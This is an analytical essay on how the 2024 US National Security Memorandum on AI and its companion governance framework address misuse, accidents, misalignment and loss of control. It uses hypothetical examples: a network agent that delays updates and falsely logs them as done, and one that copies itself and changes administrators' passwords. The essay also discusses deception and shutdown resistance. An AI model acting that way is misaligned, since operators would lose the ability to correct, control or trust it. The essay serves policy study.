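# How the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and Its Governance Framework Describe Severe AI Risks

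## The two documents and the difference between misuse and loss of control

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, the first national security memorandum on AI. On the same day the White House published a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* ("the framework"), which set rules for national security agencies' own use of AI. Neither is still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that covers the framework without naming it.

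Much of NSM-25 concerns people who might use AI to do harm, such as hackers, weapon makers and foreign intelligence services. Many AI researchers also worry that an AI system could act against the wishes of its operators, who would be unable to stop it. It is harder to tell whether the US government counted this as a threat, because the words "autonomy", "unintended" and "control" can refer to either danger.

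### What the documents were and whom they bound

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch. Presidents have used such orders since the Second World War, and each administration picks its own name for them, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Presidential Directives* (2019). Obama's were Presidential Policy Directives and Trump's are National Security Presidential Memoranda. Many are secret, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of Biden's memoranda skips several numbers, presumably because the White House never released those texts.

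In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, Randolph Moss, then acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that a presidential directive has the same substantive effect as an executive order. A directive also remains in effect after a change of president until a later president acts. NSM-25 therefore stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Biden left office.

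The memorandum bound the officials Biden addressed it to, from cabinet secretaries to the directors of the intelligence agencies, but not AI companies, whose part in testing new models was voluntary. On the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held the evening before publication, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to turn companies' voluntary promises into obligations. A senior official replied that talks with Congress were under way, but that the memorandum emphasized "making commitments ourselves as a government".

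Nobody outside the government could enforce those commitments either. The last section of NSM-25 rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its staff, and a footnote in the framework repeats this wording. If an agency skipped a test, no citizen or company could sue under the memorandum. Any pressure to comply had to come from inside the government. The heads of seven bodies, including the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, were to report to the president within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. The orders also depended on funding from Congress.

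NSM-25, which Biden had called for a year earlier in an executive order on AI, set policy and assigned tasks, many with deadlines. It gave one group of tasks to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of "frontier AI models", which the memorandum defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

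The framework, by contrast, covered AI used as a component of a national security system. Federal law defines this as an information system whose use involves intelligence, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon, among other things; NIST's glossary reproduces the definition under *national security system*. The rules applied to "covered agencies", meaning the intelligence agencies, plus any other agency when it used AI in such a system. They came under four headings: bans and restrictions on use, minimum safeguards, inventories and monitoring, and training and accountability. Most other federal uses of AI fell under a separate memorandum from the White House budget office.

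Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston described the memorandum and the framework as two parts of a whole in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They noted that the memorandum centers on frontier models, while the framework applies to all kinds of AI. The framework was also easier to amend because a committee of deputies on the National Security Council could update it without a new presidential memorandum.

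The two documents cover different situations. NSM-25 kept AISI out of evaluating AI for the government's own national security purposes and left that job to whichever agency was considering the use. The framework did not govern regulation of AI outside the agencies or the development of general-purpose tests. The same model would therefore come under the memorandum's voluntary testing when a company prepared to release it, and under the framework when an intelligence agency used it. People could lose control of a system in either situation, so a reader who wants to know how the government regarded that possibility has to check both documents.

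### Misuse, accident, misalignment and loss of control

Suppose an organization puts an AI agent in charge of its computer network. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions. This one installs updates, opens and closes accounts, and moves traffic between servers. The arrangement can go wrong in several ways.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. For example, an employee with a grudge tells an AI agent to delete the company's backups, and the agent does it. The software has worked as designed, and the intent to harm came entirely from the employee.

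An accident is unintended harm caused by error, breakdown or use in the wrong setting. For example, an AI agent might misread a log and disconnect a healthy server. The framework describes such risks when it refers to AI failure, "ineffective outputs" and the use of AI in contexts it was not intended for.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or operators did not want. For example, operators ask an AI agent to make sure a network never goes down. Its training rewarded hours without interruption, so it puts off security updates, which require a restart, and records them as complete. Nothing has broken and nobody meant harm. If a faulty log had caused the missed updates by accident, repairing it would keep the problem from recurring. But if the operators force the updates through, a misaligned agent may look for another way to avoid restarts, because it is still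 pursuing the same end.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to servers its operators do not know about and change the administrators' passwords, so that their commands no longer work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

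Misalignment and loss of control are distinct, though they often occur in the same scenario and are easy to confuse. An agent that postpones updates and has no power over passwords is misaligned but still under control, since the operators can switch it off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay controllable, but one that does not might still be kept in check by enough safety measures.

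*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that loss of control can also come about in many ways without misalignment. One is what researchers call passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. On the network, this could happen with an agent that never resists anyone, if the administrators leave everything to it for some years, until no employee understands the configuration and switching the agent off would shut down the whole organization.

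Loss of control can also be deliberate. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says a system might undermine control either because somebody designed it to or because technical problems produced behavior that nobody intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that range from accidental to intentional, including deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems. An intruder who plants an agent built to spread and resist removal causes loss of control through misuse. This possibility makes official documents hard to interpret, because a government alarmed about runaway AI could be thinking only of the intruder.

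The broader categories in common use do not help much here. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 survey separates malicious use from malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside intended parameters. The misread log and the changed passwords could both count as malfunctions in that sense.

In October 2024, loss of control was mostly a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report*, published three months later, described it as a set of hypothetical future scenarios requiring abilities well beyond those of existing systems, and found experts split between those who thought it implausible and those who thought it likely. Evidence has built up since, though unevenly. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade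 for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Only two studies addressed autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted. A brief or tentative treatment of loss of control in a 2024 document would therefore be unsurprising, and would not by itself show that the drafters dismissed the risk.

### Three questions to put to a text

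Whether a government document treats loss of control as a threat in its own right comes down to three questions about the harm it describes:

1. Can the harm occur without an ill-intentioned person?
2. Does it come from the system's own pursuit of something its operators did not want, and not merely from error or breakdown?
3. Must an agency test for it or act on it?

If the harm requires an ill-intentioned person, the document is about misuse, however autonomous the software is. The natural remedies then target people: screening users, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and guarding it against theft. These measures would have stopped the employee with the grudge but would do nothing about the agent that avoids restarts.

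If the harm comes only from error or breakdown, and not from someone misusing the system, the document is about accidents. Better reliability testing and operator training are sensible responses, and they may also help against passive loss of control. They help less against a system that performs well but has the wrong aim. Operators of such a system would want to know how it behaves when it has a reason to evade them, and they would want a shutdown mechanism that it cannot access.

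The question about agencies' duties is included because a preamble can mention almost any danger without requiring anyone to act, whereas an order to test for one gives an official a task, a deadline and a report to write. Here, the government treats loss of control as a threat in its own right if the answer to all three questions is yes. It has then recognized a danger that would remain even if every user were honest and every component worked, and it has made someone responsible for it. If any answer is no, the danger is a form of misuse, a form of accident, or something the government noticed but assigned no one to address.

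Testing duties are the hardest to judge because the same test can address both misuse and loss of control. Suppose an agency must find out whether the network agent can copy itself to a new server. The result matters equally whether the worry is an agent that escapes or a criminal who wants software that spreads. Uuk and colleagues note this overlap for autonomous replication and persuasion. It helps to ask which ingredient of the danger the test measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three that would all have to be present: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also separates motive from capability, and adds the ability to evade monitoring.

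An order to measure only an AI agent's capabilities is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than an order to measure its propensities. Capability tests make sense even if the only concern is misuse. A propensity test involves putting the agent in a situation where its instructions conflict with its own continued operation and watching what it does, which makes little sense unless someone is worried about the agent itself.

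### The classified annex

The public text of NSM-25 refers to a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues, including countering adversary use of AI". On the White House press call, an official said that most of the memorandum was unclassified and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gave a similar description in its summary.

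NSM-25 required agencies to report on how they had carried out their tasks, including those in the annex, so the annex contained orders that the public has never seen. The Energy Department and the National Security Agency were also to build up classified testing of AI models, and departments could attach classified annexes to their own guidance on AI.

This limits how far the public text can answer the three questions. If it orders a test for loss of control, the order existed whatever the annex contains, but if it doesn't, agencies may still have received such an order in secret. The official descriptions make that look fairly unlikely, since "adversary threats" suggests hostile states and their use of AI, which is misuse in the sense above. But the official said "primarily" and the memorandum uses the word "including", so the annex could also cover something else.

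## Loss of control in federal AI documents, 2023 to mid-2024

The federal government had language for severe AI risks before NSM-25. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave tasks to agencies across the government and defined the kind of model that most worried the administration. NSM-25 later used the order's definitions and remained in effect after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

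### The third danger in Executive Order 14110

The order's term is "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Its developers must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. It must be useful in many contexts. It must also be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

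1. making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or concealment.

The third example is the only part of the definition that might cover loss of control, but it doesn't specify who does the evading. If a bank trader has a model disguise forbidden trades so that the compliance department misses them, the model has permitted the trader to evade oversight by deception, which is misuse. The wording also fits the network agent that puts off security updates and records them as complete, but in that case the model itself is evading its operators' oversight.

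The grammar suggests that a person, such as the trader, uses the model to evade oversight. A model that "permits" evasion seems to make it possible for somebody else, just as the models in the first two examples help amateurs and hackers. The definition also covers models with safeguards meant to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", which suggests that the drafters had users in mind. But the choice of words suggests that the AI agent itself evades oversight. Few people would call a bank's supervision of its traders "human oversight", since "human" normally distinguishes people from machines. It would also be odd to put dodging an audit in the same class as nuclear weapons. The second reading therefore seems more natural, though the text is ambiguous.

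On either reading, the definition concerns what a model can do, so a model qualifies if someone could easily modify it to deceive its overseers, even if it has no tendency to do so. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre gave a reason for including modified models. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can undo this. Scharre called all three dangers, including the evasion of control, "somewhat speculative", but noted that the best existing models had shown early signs of such abilities.

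The order's main rule for companies depended on computing power, so applying it did not require resolving the ambiguity. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Scharre, relying on leaked information, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold. A company developing a covered model had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the parameters that determine its output), and its red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws.

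NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last is the closest to loss of control, although criminals could also make use of self-replication. The list omits deceiving overseers, which is central to the definition's third example. Scharre also pointed out that the order left open what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

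The order's other security tasks were similarly uneven. The White House gave the first two dangers their own sections, with deadlines for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and others. It also told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. Evasion of control got no such section. The most closely related agency task was NIST's general one of writing red-teaming guidelines, since the order's definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. That definition is broad enough to cover a system that resists its operators, but it does not order anyone to test for one.

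### NTIA's reading of the definition

One agency, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), did explain how it interpreted the third example. The order had asked the department to report on models whose weights anyone can download, and NTIA prepared the report. It collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

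In a footnote to its *Glossary* for the report, NTIA interpreted the provision as concerning an "as-yet speculative" danger that AI systems might escape human control by deceiving people, hiding what they do or copying themselves. NTIA thus treated the AI system as the one evading control. It also added self-replication, which the order mentions only in the reporting rule. The footnote uses the phrase "loss of control", which is absent from the order's definition.

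NTIA called the risk speculative because harm would probably require abilities beyond those of any known system, and it would require more permissions and resources than people were then giving to AI. Agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. But NTIA also noted that open weights might matter because people who download a model can strip out superficial safeguards and run it with more permissions than its developer intended. It concluded that it could not meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth in the report because work on agents was at too early a stage.

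The report's chapter on public safety accordingly covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Lack of present danger can't fully explain why it omits loss of control, because NTIA discussed weapons for several pages despite finding that no current model gave would-be weapon makers more help than information already on the internet. Weapons experts could at least describe the steps that a future model might make easier, whereas there was much less to say about an agent that did not yet work.

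NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, so it recommended monitoring. It acknowledged that with this approach, evidence of a danger might emerge only after developers had released the models that posed it. That would be especially a problem for loss of control, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

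NTIA's footnote is good evidence that part of the executive branch understood the order to cover a danger from AI systems themselves. But the footnote did not bind the drafters of NSM-25 or require any agency to act.

### The order to write a memorandum

Section 4.8 of the executive order called for the memorandum that became NSM-25. The president's national security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy were to oversee the drafting and submit a proposal within 270 days, by late July 2024. Biden signed the memorandum about three months later.

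The section required the memorandum to cover AI in national security systems and AI used for military or intelligence purposes. The memorandum had to guide agencies in adopting AI, including through practices for managing risks to people's rights and safety. It also had to direct action against the "use of AI systems by adversaries and other foreign actors" in ways that threatened the United States or its allies.

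These tasks address accidents in the government's own use of AI and misuse by foreigners. Neither requires a response to a company's model escaping its developers' control. Section 4.8 also asked in general terms for actions to address "the national security risks and potential benefits posed by AI", so the drafters were free to cover loss of control in NSM-25, but doing so would go beyond their specific instructions.

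### The Gladstone AI report

The State Department had meanwhile paid for a study that addressed loss of control much more directly. Its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The bureau already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the dangers it monitored, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract. It delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024, and the report became public on 11 March.

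Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, organized their plan around two catastrophic risks, weaponization and loss of control. They defined loss of control as a failure of alignment in which a future system becomes powerful enough to defeat every human attempt to contain it. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that outperforms people in every economically and strategically relevant domain. Egan, in the CNN story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, quoted Gladstone's explanation that such a system might resist its operators because it cannot work toward its goal if someone turns it off. This threat requires neither a malicious user nor a malfunction, and the executive order's definition only hints at it.

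During thirteen months of research, Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, and his colleagues spoke with more than 200 people, including officials in three countries, security experts, and staff at the leading AI companies. Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction challenged its analysis and recommendations. The report therefore rests mainly on expert opinion, which can reasonably show what insiders fear but is weak evidence of how likely those fears are to come true.

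Gladstone also asked technical staff at AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. Edouard Harris, the report's lead author, later put the number of people surveyed at "5-10" (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). The question covered AI incidents of any kind, so the figures are not estimates of the chance of losing control of AI.

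The recommendations went far beyond the executive order. Harris and colleagues proposed five lines of effort, beginning with interim safeguards, an observatory to track advanced AI, and controls on the supply of AI chips. The government would also prepare contingency plans and fund research on alignment, including methods that could scale to AGI. In the longer term, a new regulator would license AI development, new law would assign liability for damage, and an international agency would verify compliance. TIME highlighted the harshest proposals, which were a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model and urgent consideration of a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail terms. Four months later, NTIA declined to recommend any restriction on publishing model weights.

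Critics objected to the evidence as well as the remedies. Krietzberg stressed that the argument depended on a technology that did not exist, and quoted the report's admission that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously. The report added that there was no evidence it would behave safely either, and relied on theory informed by experiments on weaker systems. That was a fair description of what was known in early 2024, and it is a better argument for research and testing than for criminal penalties.

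Gregory Allen, who later co-wrote the CSIS analysis of NSM-25, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to cap training. Existing policy used computing thresholds to trigger reporting, and Allen saw no reason to expect that to change without an outside shock. Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, called the talk of extinction "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024) and opposed onerous limits on developers. Yet when the interviewer asked how AI could destroy humanity, Meyer named the same two categories of danger as Gladstone: weapons in the wrong hands and "humans losing control of advanced AI systems".

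In *On the Gladstone Report*, Mowshowitz (2024) mostly accepted the report's account of the danger but thought the report would not persuade an informed skeptic and found its computing thresholds too aggressive. Gladstone replied that the thresholds were only examples. Mowshowitz also thought the report defined loss of control too narrowly, because competition could push people to hand power to AI systems even if alignment succeeded. This resembles the passive loss of control described earlier.

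Some of the criticism concerned the people who wrote the report. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* noted that Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, had left Gladstone and launched a political fundraising group on AI safety the day the report came out. Jeremie Harris said Gladstone had no part in the timing.

The report's first page says that its views do not reflect those of the State Department or the government. A department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the work but repeated that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson responded by praising the executive order. TIME asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list of monitored risks and got no reply. The report therefore isn't evidence of what the government believed, but it does show that a bureau that deals with weapons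 of mass destruction thought AI worth investigating, and that officials had a clear statement of the loss-of-control threat eight months before Biden signed NSM-25. It is unclear whether the memorandum's drafters used the report.

### The AI Safety Institute before the memorandum

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced plans in London for the US AI Safety Institute, which NSM-25 would later put in charge of voluntary testing. The Commerce Department assigned the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. The institute was to develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks.

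In May 2024 AISI published a strategy with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support the institutions that would use them. These goals were broad enough to include loss of control but did not single it out. The strategy treated safety as a scientific problem that needed better measurement, which suited AISI because its parent agency writes standards and cannot license products.

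AISI needed access to AI models to evaluate them. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work with its British counterpart and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

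The executive order's reporting rule had companies run their own tests and send in the results, but this arrangement let government scientists examine a model themselves before its public release. They could look for signs of deception or self-replication if they chose to. However, the companies had joined voluntarily, and AISI could not stop a release, regardless of the test results. This was still the case eight weeks later, when Biden gave the institute a list of risks to test for.

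## Severe risks named in the memorandum, October 2024

NSM-25 names dangers from AI in that test list, in its opening statement of policy, in a list of risks that agencies had to manage when they used AI themselves, and in the definitions at the end. Together, these passages show whether NSM-25 addresses only the danger of people misusing AI.

### Misuse, accidents and falling behind

The White House wrote in section 1(c) of the memorandum that AI could, "if misused", threaten national security, strengthen authoritarianism, undermine democratic institutions, facilitate human rights abuses and weaken the international order. It added that harm could occur "even without malicious intent if AI systems and processes lack sufficient protections".

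The drafters accepted in that sentence that AI can do harm without anyone intending it, but they did not specify the cause. On the network described earlier, a lack of protections could let an agent misread a log and disconnect a healthy server, which is an accident. It could also let the agent that avoids restarts go on falsifying its records, which is misalignment. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of staff comments on the text, Scharre took the line as an acknowledgment of accidental or unintentional harm and called it "significant" because much of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind competitors. His interpretation is the more natural one, since the drafters blamed missing protections rather than anything the system might be trying to do.

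Section 1(f) warns that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not adopt AI with "responsible speed". The memorandum says that ceding the technological edge "would" greatly harm national security and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide, which is firmer than its statement that misused AI "could" threaten national security. It also lists failing to ensure the safety of American AI as one way to lose ground, so it treats safety partly as a means of staying ahead.

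Section 3.3, on managing risks, begins with the dangers of "current and near-future AI systems", "including those stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents". The word "including" allows for other causes. But "near-future" may exclude loss of control, which was still mostly a forecast in 2024. A drafter could have thought it possible but too remote to include. The section also calls for ways of testing "AI models' applicability to harmful tasks". A person normally sets a task, so the phrase fits a model that helps a criminal better than one that acts against its operators.

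### Nine risks of the government's own AI

Section 4.2(c) ordered the heads of covered agencies to "monitor, assess, and mitigate" the risks of their agencies' development and use of AI, and it named nine such risks. The table below sorts them by the kind of harm described in the section. It separates human error from other accidents because so many of the listed risks involve it. "Possible" marks a cause that the wording allows but does not describe.

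| Risk in section 4.2(c) | Misuse | Accident | Human error | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety: unintended risks to life or property | – | Yes | – | Possible |
| Privacy: harm, embarrassment or unfairness from the design or operation of AI | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Discrimination and bias, including inappropriate surveillance | – | Yes | – | – |
| Inappropriate use: operators do not understand a system's limits | – | – | Yes | – |
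| Lack of transparency: poor documentation and little public access | – | – | Yes | – |
| Lack of accountability: weak training, overreliance, and intentional or negligent misuse | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Data spillage: systems reveal training data by accident, through manipulation, or on the wrong network | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Poor performance: unsuitable training, use outside a system's scope, or bad integration into people's work | – | Yes | Yes | Possible |
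| Deliberate manipulation and misuse by foreign states and malicious actors | Yes | – | – | – |

Some of these choices are debatable. For instance, an official could violate people's privacy on purpose, although the text doesn't mention that possibility. But human error appears in six of the nine risks, and misalignment could play a part in only two.

Physical safety could cover misalignment because the memorandum does not specify a cause for the danger. Poor performance fits less clearly. The agent that avoids restarts had unsuitable training, and its false records "undermine the integrity of decision-making processes", one of the results the memorandum lists. But the agent also scores very well on the measure it learned to pursue. An official looking for poor performance would probably check for errors and inconsistency, and might consider a network that never went down a success.

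Misuse has an unusual meaning in the last row. Section 1(c) is about people who use AI to harm others, but in this row foreign states and criminals attack the AI system itself, degrading its accuracy or extracting sensitive information from it. The remedy is to secure the system against outsiders, which would not restrain the system's own behavior.

Overreliance is the risk on the list closest to passive loss of control. The list mentions "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and the concern that staff training and guidance might not prevent it. *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary by experts whom the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab brought together, raised the same concern and asked for clearer guidelines on balancing AI with human oversight. Section 4.2(c) does not describe an agency whose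 staff have forgotten how to work without AI, which is a much bigger problem than an analyst accepting a wrong answer that a supervisor can correct.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, welcomed the list. It had earlier identified six AI risks of its own, including malicious use, a race to the bottom, and taking the human out of the loop, and it thought the two sets were "easily correlated" (IST, 2024). That seems generous, because none of the nine risks resembles a race to the bottom, in which competing developers cut corners on safety.

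The list of risks in Section 4.2 is narrow because the section is about governance in an administrative sense. According to CSIS, many people in AI use "governance" broadly enough to include safety, but NSM-25 uses it mainly for who has authority to make decisions about AI and by what process. The listed risks are therefore largely ones that managers in any large organization would recognize. The list is also open-ended, since the risks "include the following", so agency heads could have added misalignment but were not required to.

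### "Unintended behavior" in the definition of AI safety

Section 7 has the broadest language. It defines "AI safety" as the mechanisms by which people and organizations reduce harm from the "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". The definition also covers the systems that contain those models and how people use them.

"Malicious use" means misuse, "misapplication" means use in the wrong setting, and "failures" and "accidents" cover breakdown and error. "Unintended behavior", in its ordinary sense, includes misalignment. The network agent's delay of security updates is an example, since nobody intended it and the agent had not broken down. Lawyers often presume that each item in a list adds something, and under that presumption "unintended behavior" should cover more than failures and accidents.

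The memorandum is repetitive. Writing in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix counted seven appearances of the phrase "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety" and compared it to a boilerplate refrain. "Failures" and "accidents" also overlap heavily. "Unintended behavior" may therefore be another near-synonym, added to avoid leaving anything out. It describes a chatbot that gives a wrong date as well as it describes an agent that resists shutdown, so the definition covers misalignment without singling it out.

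Under Section 3.3(h), eight departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy and the National Security Agency, had to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness". If safety includes preventing harm from unintended behavior, this order covers research on misalignment. One suggested topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output, which could help reveal whether a system is pursuing an aim its developers did not want. Another is human-AI interaction. Bill Drexel of CNAS approved of the attention to this topic because the history of automation suggests that the way people and machines work together is a major source of accidents.

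This is the strongest evidence in these passages that anyone had a duty concerning misalignment, but the duty is weak. The agencies had to act only "as appropriate", and their work "may include" the listed topics. An agency could have complied by spending its whole research budget on two other topics on the list, privacy technology and labels for AI-generated images.

### Definitions from the executive order

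The memorandum takes most of its definitions by reference from Executive Order 14110. Section 7(a) adopts the "definitions set forth in section 3" of that order and adds a few more, including one for AI safety.

One such term is "dual-use foundation model", whose definition includes the ambiguous example about "the evasion of human control or oversight". NSM-25 uses the term in three places without repeating that phrase. AISI had to write guidance for developers on the risks of dual-use foundation models. If an agency found that such a model "could be used to harm public safety significantly", AISI was also the government's point of contact with the developer. Agencies that released their own models trained on biological or chemical data had to follow AISI's guidance.

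So the memorandum does include the evasion of human control, but with little effect. The definition determines which models a rule covers, but does not specify which dangers an official must look for. Evasion is also only an example in that definition, so a model that helps amateurs make weapons qualifies whether or not it can deceive anyone. The three provisions add little. The rule for agencies' own models concerns biology and chemistry, and the wording about models that "could be used" to cause harm presumably refers to harm caused by people using them.

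The order's broad definition of AI red-teaming had even less effect, because NSM-25 mentions red-teaming only once, in its instructions for the Energy Department's tests of nuclear and radiological risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. After that, the memorandum depended on definitions from an order no longer in force.

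### The missing words

A search of the official text finds no instance of "misalignment", "loss of control", "catastrophic", "existential" or "deception". "Misuse" or "misused" appears 11 times, "accidents" three times and "unintended" twice. "Control" appears mostly in connection with information, as in "classified and controlled information". The passage closest to human control over AI requires military use to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control", which concerns the accountability of commanders. Forms of "align" refer to policies and values that agencies should follow, never to a model's aims.

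The terms missing from the memorandum were already in use by October 2024. Gladstone had used "loss of control" in its report for the State Department, NTIA had used it in July 2024, and the executive order mentioned "deception". Later texts show that officials can name the danger when they want to. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists American examples, including California's requirement that AI developers report loss of control as a critical safety incident and a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department evaluate its likelihood. These texts all date from 2025, when there was more evidence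 about the risk, so they are not quite a fair standard for the memorandum.

A word search of NSM-25 can mislead, however. As CSIS pointed out, the memorandum never mentions China by name, yet most of it explains how the United States intends to outcompete China. It also never uses the word "catastrophic", but it orders tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, so it almost certainly treats them as serious. Nor can a search cover the classified annex.

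The missing words are therefore weak evidence of what officials believed and better evidence of what they had to do. An agency can work to counter China without seeing the name, because the memorandum gives it dozens of tasks that serve that purpose. Loss of control has no comparable set of tasks in the sections examined here. A civil servant searching NSM-25 for assignments would not have found one with that name, and would have had to infer it from a definition on the last pages.

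### Two interpretations of the memorandum

NSM-25 can be read as a memorandum about misuse and competition, with some protection for civil liberties. It could also be read as defining safety broadly enough to make misalignment a government concern too.

Most early commentators on the memorandum emphasized misuse and competition. Experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) summarized its purposes as speeding up AI development, widening adoption by national security agencies, and helping other countries do the same. Among them, Hanna Dohmen thought that competition with China "looms large as a backdrop", and Sam Bresnick saw a fear of strategic surprise. When they mentioned dangerous uses of commercial AI, they meant uses by "bad actors". Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read the memorandum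 as proof that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired the memorandum.

Critics described the memorandum in much the same way. Writing in Just Security, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, called it "a call to action" more than a call for restraint. Hendrix counted 45 uses of "safety" but thought its underlying purpose was to prepare the bureaucracy to put AI into every part of military, intelligence and police work. Other contributors objected to its narrow prohibitions and weak outside oversight. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute attributed the guardrails to worries about malicious actors and about misuse contrary to American values. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) gives cyberattacks,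 unauthorized extraction of sensitive information, and harassment as examples of "misuse and accidents", though all three are usually deliberate.

Even organizations that campaign about extreme AI risks did not claim that the memorandum addressed loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's *White House Issues First National Security Memo on AI* covered American leadership, espionage, testing and banned uses. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) praised the memorandum as a step toward addressing "the risks inherent in unchecked AI development", especially in defense and weapons, and warned against a purely competitive approach. Both groups wrote short reactions within days and could easily have missed a phrase in a definition, but they had strong reason to notice and announce a new federal commitment on loss of control.

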